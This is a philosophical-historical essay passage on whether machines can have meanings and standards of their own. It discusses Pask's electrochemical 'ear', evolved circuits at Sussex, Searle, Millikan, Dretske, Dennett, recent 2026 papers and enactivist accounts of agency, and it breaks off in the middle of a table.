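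Pask had more success with a metal salt. He put several small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a limited supply of current. Iron came out of the solution at the more negative electrodes and grew into fine threads along the paths where most current flowed. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it attracted more current. A thread that carried none dissolved back into the acid. The threads competed for the limited current, although unstable neighbours sometimes merged.

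The network also kept traces of its past. When Pask redistributed the current, a new network slowly formed. If he then restored the original distribution, the old network tended to regrow, and it did so faster the longer it had been stable before the change.

To train the cell, Pask connected one or more electrodes to an output device and increased the current when he wanted to reward the response. The extra current allowed more growth but did not specify its shape. Vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution affect how threads grow. A structure that happened to respond to vibration in a way that brought more current was more likely to last.

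One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and Beer cut some of the threads and found that they grew back. Pask then suggested a harder test, in which the cell would have to respond to sound to survive. They lowered a microphone from an upstairs window into Baker Street to pick up the dawn traffic. Beer remembered Pask studying the cell and saying, "It's growing an ear."

Pask later reported growing a network that responded to a 50 Hz tone and, with further training, distinguished it from a 100 Hz tone. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, put the training time at about half a day. Pask also grew networks that responded to magnetism and to differences in acidity.

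The evidence for this is thin. In recollections published in 2001, Beer couldn't remember exactly how he and Pask had rewarded the cell, and the passages that Bird and Di Paolo quote don't explain how the microphone was connected to it. If the microphone drove a loudspeaker near the dish, the threads had to pick up the vibrations themselves. If it sent an electrical signal to the electrodes, Beer and Pask had supplied the sound sensor. The later experiments are better documented, because Pask described them in print in 1959, and he went on to study such cells at the University of Illinois. But Bird and Di Paolo found the experimental details unclear and knew of no independent replication. Pask probably did grow structures that responded to sound, but it is unclear how reliably they distinguished the two tones.

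### Adapting responses, sensors and goals

The hearing researcher Peter Cariani (1998) used Pask's cell to distinguish two kinds of learning. A machine can learn to respond differently to a fixed set of sensor readings, as the factory's sorting machine did when it learned to rely on the coil, or it can change its sensors and so change what its readings are about. Cariani calls the second ability a degree of *epistemic autonomy*, because the designer no longer has to foresee which features of the world will matter. In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues compare changing responses to making new words from a fixed alphabet, and changing sensors to adding letters.

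A Khepera, a small research robot, learned to judge from an object's size whether it was light enough to pick up. Nobody had given the robot that rule, but it learned it using the sensors it came with. If the heavy and light objects had been the same size, the robot would have needed another way to tell them apart.

Cariani does not develop the possibility that a machine might also adapt its goals. In his scheme, a machine's responses and sensors change so that it does better by "evaluative criteria" that are already in place. In a later abstract, *The functional organization of self-constructing observer-actors*, he describes purposive systems as having embedded goals that they can pursue autonomously.

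To show what a new sensor can do, Cariani draws a set of As and Bs that no straight line can separate on two features. Suppose that each feature, x and y, can be 0 or 1, and that there are four letters:

A: (0, 0) and (1, 1)

B: (0, 1) and (1, 0)

A straight line separates the letters for which ax + by > c from those for which ax + by < c, where c is some number. If both As are on the "greater" side, then 0 > c and a + b > c, and adding these gives a + b > 2c. If both Bs are on the "less" side, then b < c and a < c, so a + b < 2c. These can't both be true, and swapping the sides leads to the same contradiction.

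Cariani's third feature is whether a letter is plain or in outline. If the As are plain (0) and the Bs are outlined (1), the letters become points in three dimensions:

A: (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0)

B: (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1)

A flat sheet halfway up the third axis now separates them.

A program could separate these four letters without a new sensor. It could multiply the first two readings to get a third number, xy, and then calculate x + y − 2xy, which is 0 for both As and 1 for both Bs. But if an A and a B had the same readings on every existing feature, any calculation would give the same result for both. Cariani also says that no amount of computation can make up for information the features don't contain. Suppose the bolt factory wants to hold back bolts that are still too hot to pack. If a hot bolt gives the same image and pulse as a cold one, no program can use those readings to tell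 them apart.

The engineers could add a thermometer, but Cariani notes that old sensors can also provide new information. One way is to put an instrument in front of them, such as a Geiger counter, which turns radiation into clicks people can hear. Another is to act on a thing and see what happens. A sorting machine with an arm could put a drop of water on each bolt and use its camera to look for steam. The immune system does something closer to what Pask's cell did. It produces many slightly different antibodies and makes more of those that bind well to an invader.

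### Evolved circuits

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex began using a program modelled on natural selection to design electronic circuits. The program starts with random designs, scores each one, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats the scoring and copying many times. Thompson (1997) used this method in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* to design a circuit that would output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone.

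He used a 10 × 10 corner of a reconfigurable chip. Each of the 100 cells could act as a simple logic gate, and 1,800 bits determined what the cells did and how they were connected. The cells had no clock, and he allowed no external timing components. Each cell passed on a signal in a few nanoseconds, but a cycle of the tones lasted roughly 100,000 times as long. Many people therefore thought the task was impossible.

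A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones of two frequencies in random order, and scored the circuit on the difference between its average output voltages for each frequency. The best circuit in the first generation gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one was more or less copying its input to its output. The output looked right on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The experiment took two to three weeks.

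Thompson then held the outputs of various cells at fixed values to find which ones the circuit needed. Some cells mattered even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers had meant its gates to switch between two voltages, but selection favoured anything in the transistors' behaviour that improved the score. The chip gained a way, which nobody had designed, of telling a long cycle from a short one, but it did not gain a new sensor, since Thompson supplied the input wire.

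Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, got a new sensor by accident. Bird and Layzell describe how he built a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in many ways, and tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal by itself. His first attempts failed because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so he also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of his 20 runs then produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

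Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They amplified radio waves from nearby computers, and these waves were stable enough during the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch gave the circuits the very high input resistance they needed. If someone put a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose. When Bird and colleagues described the experiment in the journal Leonardo, an editing error credited the researchers with arranging the aerial. The journal later printed a correction that credited the circuits instead.

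Bird and Layzell call the radio only the second device, after Pask's, to construct a sensor in much the way evolution does. They think this was possible because both devices operated in the physical world and consisted of parts with no fixed function that were sensitive to many influences. They argue that a simulation could not do the same, since a programmer has to specify in advance what can affect a sensor. When they simulated Layzell's working oscillators, the circuits failed to oscillate, even though the simulation included all the stray capacitance they expected. But this shows only that the simulation left something out. Bird and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether pure computation can produce new basic elements.

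This openness to the surroundings made the circuits fragile. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed an oscillator's frequency by as much as 30%, and some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

### What has followed

Bird and colleagues wrote in 2003 that no robot had yet built its own sensors. In *Metasensor* (2024), Braccini found that little work had been done on the evolution of sensors since Pask and Thompson, mainly because a robot cannot readily change the physical material of its sensors. Buying a sensor is also usually easier than growing one.

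Most of the later work that Braccini reviews adjusts sensors a designer has already supplied. In 1996 Balakrishnan and Honavar evolved the positions and ranges of a robot's sensors together with its control program, and the resulting robots used fewer sensors than they had available. In 2005 Olsson and colleagues described a robot that continually changed how it encoded its sensor readings to maximize the information they carried. One robot arm came closer to Pask's device by reshaping its own tip with melted adhesive, but the process was expensive and worked only with that material.

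Braccini proposes adding a layer, the metasensor, between the world and a robot's existing sensors. It would have many general-purpose sensors and an adaptable network that would search for a way to present their signals so that the robot did its task. Braccini reports no experiment with it. A designer would still choose the layer's sensors, so it would mostly learn new responses to a larger set of readings. Programs that form their own categories from fixed sensors also mostly learn new responses to the readings those sensors provide.

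### Who decides what counts as success

The engineers at the bolt factory chose which feature to detect, but nobody made that choice for Pask's cell or Layzell's radio. A person still decided what to reward. Pask increased the current when the cell responded to sound, and he could just as well have done so when it ignored sound. Thompson had to work considerably on his scoring rule. An earlier version, which registered only whether the output was above or below the chip's switching voltage, failed. He also had to adjust the final version so that a circuit would gain no points by connecting its input straight to its output.

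The radio scored highly under Layzell's rule, but he had wanted an oscillator and did not count it as a success. Nothing in the circuit made his purpose, rather than his formula, the standard of success, just as nothing in the sorting machine made shape, rather than magnetism, the correct property to sort by.

Beer thought the ear was the first artificial system he had seen adopt a filter that helped it survive. But Pask had introduced survival as a supposition, and the two men controlled the current. The threads did dissolve without current, though, and later theories in which standards arise from survival start from this kind of dependence.

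Ashby had already shown how easily a machine's goal can change. Suppose a machine rearranges itself until its input stays between 0 and 10, and the input is 5a − 20, where a is an outside quantity such as room temperature. The machine will keep a between 4 and 6. If someone changes the input to 5a + 5, the same machine will keep a between −1 and 1, so whatever sets the constant also determines the machine's goal.

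Cariani can reply that autonomy comes in degrees. He claims only that a device which adapts its sensors has some epistemic autonomy relative to its designer, and that the more it can change about its sensors, the more control it has over what it can find out. He accepts that Pask's cell found its own criteria of relevance only in an extremely limited way. Animals fit this account too, since natural selection shaped their eyes and ears, and no animal chose the test those organs had to pass. This is a good answer to the objection that a reward set by the experimenter makes everything about the device designer-specified. But Cariani's degrees measure only a machine's control over what it detects. If Pask had grown a cell with a hundred new sensors, it would have had much more epistemic autonomy by this measure, but he would still have decided when to reward it with more current.

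## Whether a machine's meanings belong to its designer, from 1980

Pask decided what to reward, but his cell's response to a 50 Hz tone might still have been about the tone in its own right. Or it might have been about the tone only because people had arranged it that way, as a petrol gauge's reading is about petrol. From 1980, philosophers argued over these two possibilities, using computers as their main examples.

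John Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he didn't, although the story never mentions this. Some AI researchers held that a program of this kind literally understood the story.

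Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing a program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English that tell him which Chinese shapes to hand out in response to the shapes that come in. The people outside call the batches a story about hamburgers and questions about it, and they call what he hands back answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what they are about.

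As far as standards of correctness are concerned, the argument runs:

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape alone.
2. Someone can follow such rules perfectly while the symbols mean nothing to him, so following them isn't enough to give the symbols meaning.
3. A symbol can be true or false only if it means something.
4. So if a computer's answers are true or false, something besides the program makes them so.

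Suppose a misprint in the rulebook leads Searle to hand out the Chinese for "yes, he ate it". He has followed his rules correctly, and only the people outside can tell that the answer is false. Searle concluded that whatever intentionality computers seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them.

This conclusion goes further than step 4, which doesn't establish where the meaning comes from. Some of Schank's colleagues suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols would be connected to real hamburgers. Searle replied that he could do the robot's computing too. Some of the shapes he received would come from the camera and some he handed out would move the legs, but he wouldn't know it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the man in the room would come to understand. But a connection with hamburgers might fix what a symbol is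 about even if nobody inside the robot knows about the connection, and several later theories depend on this possibility.

Searle objected to the idea that a program is enough for thought, not to machines being made by people. He thought that an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and that one with a different chemistry perhaps could too. His argument therefore does not support the view that anything with a designer can have only its designer's meanings.

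### Borrowed meaning

In *Semantic engines* (1981), the American philosopher John Haugeland described the view that computers have only derived intentionality, because their symbols get their meaning from us, as smoke signals and writing do. He was not convinced that this had to be true of every computer.

Users can't make a machine's symbols mean whatever they like. Suppose a machine prints the string 71÷92× and others that look just as random. The ten digits and five arithmetical signs may be a code, and there are over a trillion ways to swap their meanings. Under one scheme, the string reads 1 = 83 + 7, which is false, as are the machine's other outputs. Under another, it reads 9 = 27 ÷ 3, which is true, and so are the others. Haugeland argues that the second scheme is the better interpretation because schemes like it are so rare and because it lets people predict what the machine will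 print.

But this gives the machine a standard only if we have already decided that it is doing arithmetic. If it later printed a string that we would read as 9 = 28 ÷ 3, someone could call this an error, or could follow Kripke's sceptic and say that the machine had been computing some other function. Haugeland makes a similar point about chess computers. The rule "Never trade your queen for a pawn" always prevents that trade but doesn't always lead to the best move. If a computer follows the rule and misses the best move, whether it has made a mistake depends on which result we specify.

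Haugeland also asked what original intentionality would require. If it isn't a divine gift, he thought, it must depend on how a thing is built and how it tends to behave in its surroundings. A book does not respond to what is written in it, which is one reason for attributing its claims to the author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and change them when it met contrary evidence, and he found it hard to see why those opinions would not be its own. He left open whether anyone could build one, and later developed a much more demanding account of what such a robot would have to do.

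### Correctness from history

Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) bases the standard of correctness on a thing's history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is the reason there are hearts today. This makes pumping the heart's *proper function*. A stopped heart still has this function, so it has failed at something, whatever anyone thinks about it. A part can even have a function it usually fails to perform, as with sperm, most of which never reach an egg.

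The same reasoning applies to signals. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. This has helped beavers only when there was danger, so a slap means danger, and a beaver that slaps at a drifting log has misrepresented the log. Kripke had argued that nothing in a slipping gear marks the slip as a malfunction. Millikan can agree, because on her account a malfunction is a failure to do what caused earlier parts of the same kind to be copied.

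The coil in the sorting machine gets its function from the engineers who installed it. Thompson's evolved chip is a less clear case. The cells it needed had survived repeated copying because they raised its score, so by Millikan's reasoning their function was to tell the two tones apart, though nobody had assigned it to them. But Thompson had written the scoring rule, so he had decided what would get a circuit copied.

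### The frog and the pellet

Knowing the history may not be enough to say what a signal means. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond to small dark things moving across its view. In a pond these are usually insects, and the frog snaps at them. It will also snap at and swallow a lead pellet tossed past it.

If the signal from the frog's eye means "fly", it is false when the pellet goes by. If it means "small dark moving thing", it is true, and any mistake happens later in the frog's brain. The signal could also mean "fly or pellet", but if its meaning includes everything that triggers it, the frog can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

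The frog's ancestors survived because they snapped at flies, but also because they snapped at small dark things, most of which were flies. Millikan answers that snapping at dark things helped only when they were food, so the signal means food and responding to the pellet is a mistake. Karen Neander later argued that the signal means "small, dark and moving", because an eye that responds to the pellet is working as it should.

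Daniel Dennett partly agrees with Millikan. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), he discusses the wiring that many animals, from fish to people, have for detecting patterns that are symmetrical about a vertical axis. Valentino Braitenberg had asked what would have looked symmetrical in this way before there were churches and bridges, and his answer was another animal facing you. In a fish, the detector sets off preparations for flight. "Someone is looking at you" therefore describes what the detector is for better than the more cautious "symmetry" does, even though the detector also responds to harmless patterns. A more discriminating detector might have been too slow to be worth having. But Dennett doubts that there is a precise answer to whether the detector means "predator" or "predator, rival or mate".

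### Learning without a designer

Fred Dretske wanted functions that did not depend on anyone's purposes. When a doorbell's wiring is sound, a ring shows that someone is pressing the button, but a ring caused by a short circuit doesn't show this, whatever the bell was designed to do. That ring counts as wrong only because people gave the bell a job, and Dretske noted that the ring might have meant something else if their purposes had been different.

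He thought learning could give an internal state its job instead. Suppose a young jay eats a monarch butterfly and gets sick. Some state of its brain responds to orange and black wings, and because that state occurred with a nasty meal, it now makes the jay turn away. The state's job is now to warn of nasty butterflies. If the jay refuses a harmless butterfly with similar wings, it has made a mistake, and we can explain why this is a mistake without mentioning a designer.

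Natural selection could have given jays an inborn aversion to monarch butterflies, but Dretske did not think this would be enough for a belief. Selection would explain why jays wired this way exist, whereas he wanted the meaning of a state to explain why a particular jay behaves as it does. He accepted that, on this view, there are no innate beliefs. He also concluded, in a letter that Dennett quotes, that people could in principle build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start.

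The sorting machine seems to qualify. At first, the height of the coil's pulse had no particular influence on which bin a part went to. Training increased its influence because high pulses coincided with the label "bolt". The engineers never gave pulse height this job, so on Dretske's account it acquired that job through learning.

The job is harder to identify because the training history fits two descriptions of it, as the frog's history does. If pulse height was recruited to indicate bolts, the machine was wrong about the stainless-steel ones, but if it was recruited to indicate a strong magnetic response, the machine was right about them.

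The engineers also chose the labels. If they had wanted to separate parts by thread size, training would have recruited some other measurement. Dretske's remark about the doorbell suggests that the function is therefore assigned, but choosing what is learned isn't enough to show this. An experimenter who gives a pigeon grain for pecking at a green light could just as easily have chosen red, and teachers choose much of what children learn. But the experimenter did not make grain good for a hungry pigeon, whereas the engineers did write the rule that makes disagreement with a label something to reduce. Without that rule, a mismatch would have no consequences for the program, so the engineers set the standard, even though the machine found its own way of meeting it.

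Jerry Fodor raised another difficulty for Dretske, who needs a line between the learning period, when responses help to fix what a state means, and the time afterwards, when they can be mistaken. Fodor asked whether anything marks the end of learning. In the factory, the engineers draw the line Dretske needs when they decide to stop training and freeze the program.

Unlike a jay, a trained program can be copied. Suppose the company copies its program to a second factory. The copy sorts exactly as the original does, but it has never learned anything, so Dretske seems committed to saying that it has no meanings of its own at first. Millikan avoids this problem because, on her account, functions are passed on by copying. The difference matters for language models because a company may train a network once and then run thousands of copies.

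### A coin detector goes to Panama

Dennett's example is the device that accepts quarters in an American drinks machine. It enters a certain state when it accepts a coin, and it sometimes enters the same state for a worthless metal slug. Accepting the slug is a mistake only because the owners want quarters.

Now suppose somebody ships the device to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, Panama had American mints strike quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines could not tell the two coins apart. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise picks the device because it can detect quarter-balboas, then detecting them is now its function. It is right about the first one it accepts, and it would be wrong to accept a US quarter. If the device arrives by accident, its first acceptance means neither "US quarter" nor "quarter-balboa". Nothing inside the device has changed, and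 adding a counter that records its years of service in America wouldn't settle what its acceptances mean.

Searle, Fodor and Dretske could accept all this, because the device is only an artefact. Dennett claims that people are no different. He asks you to imagine that you want to see the 25th century, so you have yourself frozen inside a robot built to keep you safe until 2401. The robot must find energy and avoid danger without help, which requires it to make plans, learn from mistakes and bargain with other robots. It can report on its own states, and another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. If no artefact can have more than derived intentionality, then the robot's plans and opinions get their meaning only from your purpose in building it.

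But Richard Dawkins had described people in much the same way, as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve their genes. If the robot's meanings are derived because it exists to preserve you, then so are ours, since we exist to preserve our genes. Dennett accepts this conclusion, calling human intentionality real but derived. He thinks that if any intentionality deserves to be called original, it is that of natural selection.

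Dennett also accepts that what we mean is sometimes indeterminate. Suppose people who know no chemistry have a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene and they call it glug. He thinks there may be nothing in their past or present that settles whether this is a mistake, and that in that case there is no fact about it.

### Replies to Dennett

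The most obvious reply is that genes and natural selection, unlike a robot's engineer, have no purposes to pass on. If people didn't borrow their meanings from an earlier mind, those meanings seem to be original after all.

Dennett agrees that evolution has no foresight and represents nothing, but he sees this as an advantage. If every meaning came from an earlier one, the series would never end, so the first must come from something that represents nothing. Selection can still favour a heart for its pumping and not its noise, and functions require no more discrimination than that. *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* quotes a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it, and Dennett thinks the critic understood the theory correctly.

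This answer defends functions without a designer, but it weakens the comparison with the robot. If evolution has no meanings, we can't have derived ours from it in the way a map derives its meaning from a mapmaker. Dennett has shown that human meanings have a history and that questions about function apply to everyone's thoughts, but it doesn't follow that our meanings are derived from something else.

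The two cases also differ in who can change the standard. The franchise holder can give the coin detector a new job, and your robot's builders could repair it if it stopped protecting you. Natural selection never repairs an individual or overrides what she means. People who use contraception act against the "purpose" of their genes, but that purpose has no authority over them. But a robot left alone until 2401 would be in a similar position, so this difference depends on whether someone is still in charge of the machine, not on whether someone made it.

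Another reply is that people, unlike coin detectors, simply know what they mean. Dennett answers that this assumption is what is in dispute. Millikan calls it "meaning rationalism" and also rejects it. She holds that a thought can have a definite meaning even if the thinker has no special authority about what it is.

Fodor tried to explain meaning without appealing to history. Suppose someone mistakes a cow for a horse and says "horse". Cows can make her say it only because horses do, but horses would make her say it even if cows didn't. Fodor took this one-way dependence to show that the word means horse. Dennett objects that the same test doesn't rule out the word meaning "horse or something that looks like one".

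Fodor thought artefacts had only derived meaning, but his test would give the sorting machine a meaning that no engineer intended. Carbon-steel bolts make the machine choose the left-hand bin only because strongly magnetic things do, and strongly magnetic things would still do so if no bolt did. By this test, choosing that bin means "strongly magnetic", so the machine was right about the stainless bolts, even though the factory still has the wrong parts in its boxes.

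### Credit scores and language models

Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask similar questions in *Making AI Intelligible* about an imaginary program called SmartCredit. A bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness, and the bank shows her a network with ten layers of 128 artificial neurons. This doesn't answer her question, because the same starting network could have learned to estimate people's political affiliation or guess their favourite films if it had been given other training data.

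Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever look for the answer outside the network, in its causal history and its relations to the world. Philosophers had already developed such theories for human speakers. In Kripke's account of names, for example, some people fix what a name refers to, and later speakers preserve that reference by intending to use the name as others do. Cappelen and Dever argue that these theories are too closely tied to how humans happen to do things, and that a more abstract version could apply to AI systems. For the part of an output that says something about someone, they also consider a function-based theory like Millikan's.

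SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases in which human assessors had scored people. If that history fixes what a score of 550 means, the bank can't change the meaning just by deciding to read the number differently. But the history fits two meanings, "a poor credit risk" and "someone the old assessors would have marked down". If the assessors were unfair to people from one district, a network that learned to be equally unfair would be wrong on the first meaning and right on the second. The bank would presumably insist on the first because of what it wants the scores for. So content that comes from a machine's own history can still depend on people's purposes.

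*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, published in June 2026, denies that language models have original intentionality, which it calls intrinsic. It contrasts a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that displays 22°C. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, but if the room is colder than 22°C, the thermometer is only malfunctioning, because the reading means nothing to it. The paper likens language models to the thermometer. They learn to predict the next piece of text, and their training score measures how well they capture patterns in language, not whether their output is true.

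That fact about training doesn't settle the matter, because natural selection also rewarded something other than truth, leaving offspring, and still produced animals that are right about many things. Developers now also train models by rewarding answers that a checker marks correct, so truth can affect the score, although people still choose the checker. The paper adds that models trained on text alone have no contact with what words stand for, and that models that also take in images or sound still rely too heavily on text. These are better reasons for doubt, but more contact with the world would weaken them.

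The argument therefore depends mostly on the requirement that a state must have meaning for the system itself. The paper uses this requirement to answer functionalists, who hold that anything with the right causal organisation has the corresponding mental states. It argues that matching inputs and outputs does not show that they mean anything to the system. This is fair, but the paper gives no independent test of when they do. Its best example is a model that generates the claim that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without treating either answer as binding. People contradict themselves too, but others can hold them to what they said before.

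Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for brains and machines alike. The April paper defines the "intelligence density" of a system as

log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its full description. Outputs are independent if knowing one is no help in predicting another. A multiplication table needs a new entry for every new product, so its density falls towards zero as it grows. A short program for long multiplication can handle numbers of any length without itself getting longer, so its density increases without limit. Choi says that such a system knows its domain, and identifies intentionality with the existence of a finite mechanism that produces correct, independent outputs across the domain. It makes no difference whether the mechanism is in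 a brain or a computer.

Choi presents this as a rival framework, not as a refutation of Searle on his own terms. The paper also sets aside how the mechanism came about, which for Millikan and Dretske determines whether an output is correct. In Choi's framework, correctness depends on the domain, which someone has to specify. For example, 1 + 1 = 0 is wrong in ordinary arithmetic but right in a number system that contains only 0 and 1.

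This puts the standard outside the machine again. Like the faulty adding chip, a short program that never carries would suit cipher clerks but not accountants. Choi argues that such ambiguities disappear once the domain is fixed, but Kripke's sceptic was asking what fixes it. If intentionality requires correct outputs, whether the program has intentionality will depend on whose domain we choose. Yet Choi holds that the mechanism's existence doesn't depend on an observer. The framework treats brains and machines equally, but only by leaving both without a standard of their own.

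### What each side has to assume

Even if a program alone has no meanings, concluding that a machine's meanings belong to its designer requires a further assumption, that a standard someone builds into a thing for her own purposes remains hers, whatever the thing later does or learns. Children who are taught standards are a counterexample unless something else distinguishes them from machines. Evolution's lack of a designer can't be the whole difference, because the children's teachers had purposes too.

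Anyone who thinks a machine's history can give it meanings of its own must assume that being selected or recruited for a job is enough, even if success at the job makes no difference to the machine. Millikan's theory allows this, since a heart has a function even though nothing matters to it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* denies that selection or recruitment is enough in such cases. Dennett must instead assume that once we have the best account of what a state is for, there is no further fact about what it means or whose meaning it is.

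The pigeon and the sorting machine show why the assumption about history is hard to accept when applied to machines. Both learned from a signal that a person controlled, and both found their own way of responding to it. A pigeon that keeps pecking at the wrong light goes hungry, but the sorting machine can fill every box with the wrong parts and run just as well as before until someone at the factory decides to retrain it.

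## Standards that come from staying alive, from 1991

Enactivists think that standards begin with facts like the pigeon's hunger. Enactivism is an approach to the mind that Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They held that an organism's body and needs determine which features of its surroundings matter to it. The organism does not start with a ready-made world of things and then work out what to do about them.

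The approach grew out of the idea of *autopoiesis*, which Varela and his fellow Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana had developed in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system continuously produces the parts and the boundary that make it up. In a living cell, chemical reactions make the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. The cell makes itself in this way, whereas a bolt factory makes bolts and depends on builders and mechanics for its upkeep.

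Enactivists get from here to standards in four steps:

1. A living system consists of processes that keep one another going, and each would run down without the others.
2. The system can therefore cease to exist, and it lasts only as long as it does certain things, such as taking in food and repairing its membrane.
3. Some conditions help it to continue and others threaten it.
4. Those conditions are good or bad for the system itself, whether or not anybody is watching it or has a use for it.

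In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an organism has to keep doing something in order to exist, whereas a stone stays the same stone without doing anything. They conclude that there is something an organism ought to do, for its own sake and not for an observer's.

Step 4 is the hard one. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting wax and drawing in air, and a draught can put it out. Few people would say the draught is bad for the flame, or that the flame ought to have responded to it. So enactivists need to explain what a cell has that a flame lacks.

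An account that derives standards from staying alive, if it works, has an advantage over one based on selected functions. Suppose a chemist assembles a simple cell from scratch. It has no ancestors, so nothing in it has been selected for anything, but a leak in its membrane would already be bad for it.

### Better and worse

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo objected that autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a system either keeps up its organisation or doesn't. A cell with an hour to live in a drying puddle is as autopoietic as one in a pond. Autopoiesis alone therefore can't explain how things could go badly for a cell, since the cell is fully autopoietic until it dies and no longer exists afterwards.

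His remedy was a further property, *adaptivity*. Let d be the distance between the cell's present state and the nearest state in which it would die, measured, for example, by how far its internal salt concentration is from a fatal level. Autopoiesis requires only that d stays above 0. When d is small, an adaptive cell also behaves differently depending on whether d is shrinking or growing. If d is shrinking, the cell changes itself or its relation to its surroundings so that d shrinks more slowly or starts to grow.

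Ashby's homeostat did something similar, but its relay closed only after a magnet had swung past the limit. This did not harm the magnet, but an organism that waited that long would be dead, so adaptivity requires responding to the trend toward the limit. Adaptivity, which a flame in a draught lacks, also gives the cell degrees of success, since the cell can respond too late or too weakly and still survive.

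### The bacterium and the false sugar

The enactivists' favourite example is a bacterium looking for food. *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight run, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It can't steer towards sugar, but it tumbles less often while the concentration is rising, so it spends more time swimming up the gradient than down it.

Sugar is food only for something that can use it. *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, by Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, repeats a description of glucose as an "object worth pursuing" for the bacterium. The paper adds that this status is not a chemical property of glucose, because other substances can have it too.

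In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards certain chemicals it can hardly use, and that mutants unable to digest a sugar still swim towards it. A bacterium that lingers around a sugar it can't digest uses energy and gets none back. On the enactive account, it is doing badly regardless of any biologist's interests.

Whether the bacterium can leave the false sugar depends on what controls its swimming. If only its surface receptors do, it will stay there until it starves. Its failure will be real, but it won't detect it, just as the sorting machine didn't detect its own failure when its coil warmed up. If the swimming also depends on the cell's energy supply, the false sugar will stop attracting it. *E. coli* has some control of this second kind, through a receptor that responds to changes in its energy supply. Barandiaran and colleagues also use a bacterium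 whose swimming depends on its metabolism as their model agent.

The example falls far short of showing that the bacterium has a world of objects. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, it detects only a series of changing intensities. We can see it moving through space towards a lump of sugar, but it has no access to its own movement, let alone to the lump. It sorts what it meets into things to approach and things to avoid, which is a crude criterion for kinds. Its behaviour doesn't depend on whether there is one lump or two, or whether this is the same lump as before.

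Froese and colleagues raise the more general worry that if a system's organisation is enough to cause everything it does, its ends seem to make no difference to its behaviour. One could describe the bacterium's chemistry completely and never mention that starving is bad for it. They propose that a theory of purposes should make a measurable difference, and suggest, speculatively, that the influence of meaning shows up as extra unpredictability in the body. They would then have to explain how this differs from noise, since putting dice in the sorting machine gave it no standards. A simpler reply is that the chemistry and the norm belong to the same organisation, and that a norm need not be an additional cause, just as a rule of chess does not move the pieces.

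### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues turned these ideas into a test. A system is an agent only if it meets three conditions.

To set its own standards, a system must first be an individual, meaning that it marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because it suits us to group them. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would need another observer, and so on. A cell ends the regress because its processes depend on one another and together make its boundary. For enactivists, then, the organism is the first object that doesn't depend on how an observer groups things.

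An agent must also be the source of what it does, a condition they call *interactional asymmetry*. They considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and is still acting. Someone who dives off a cliff falls in almost the same way as someone who slips, so the statistics of the fall don't help much either. They settled on the idea that an agent changes the terms of its own interaction with the world:

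dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), for some p in Q, during a limited time

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. In the first two equations, neither side has priority. The third adds an asymmetry because the agent's state changes one of the conditions, p. The diver changes such a condition when she uses her leg muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air, after which gravity causes nearly all of her motion.

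The last condition is *normativity*, which requires that the system regulate its interactions by norms of its own. These examples, which Barandiaran and colleagues give, show how the conditions come apart:

| Case | An individual? | Source of the interaction? | Serves its own norm? | An agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
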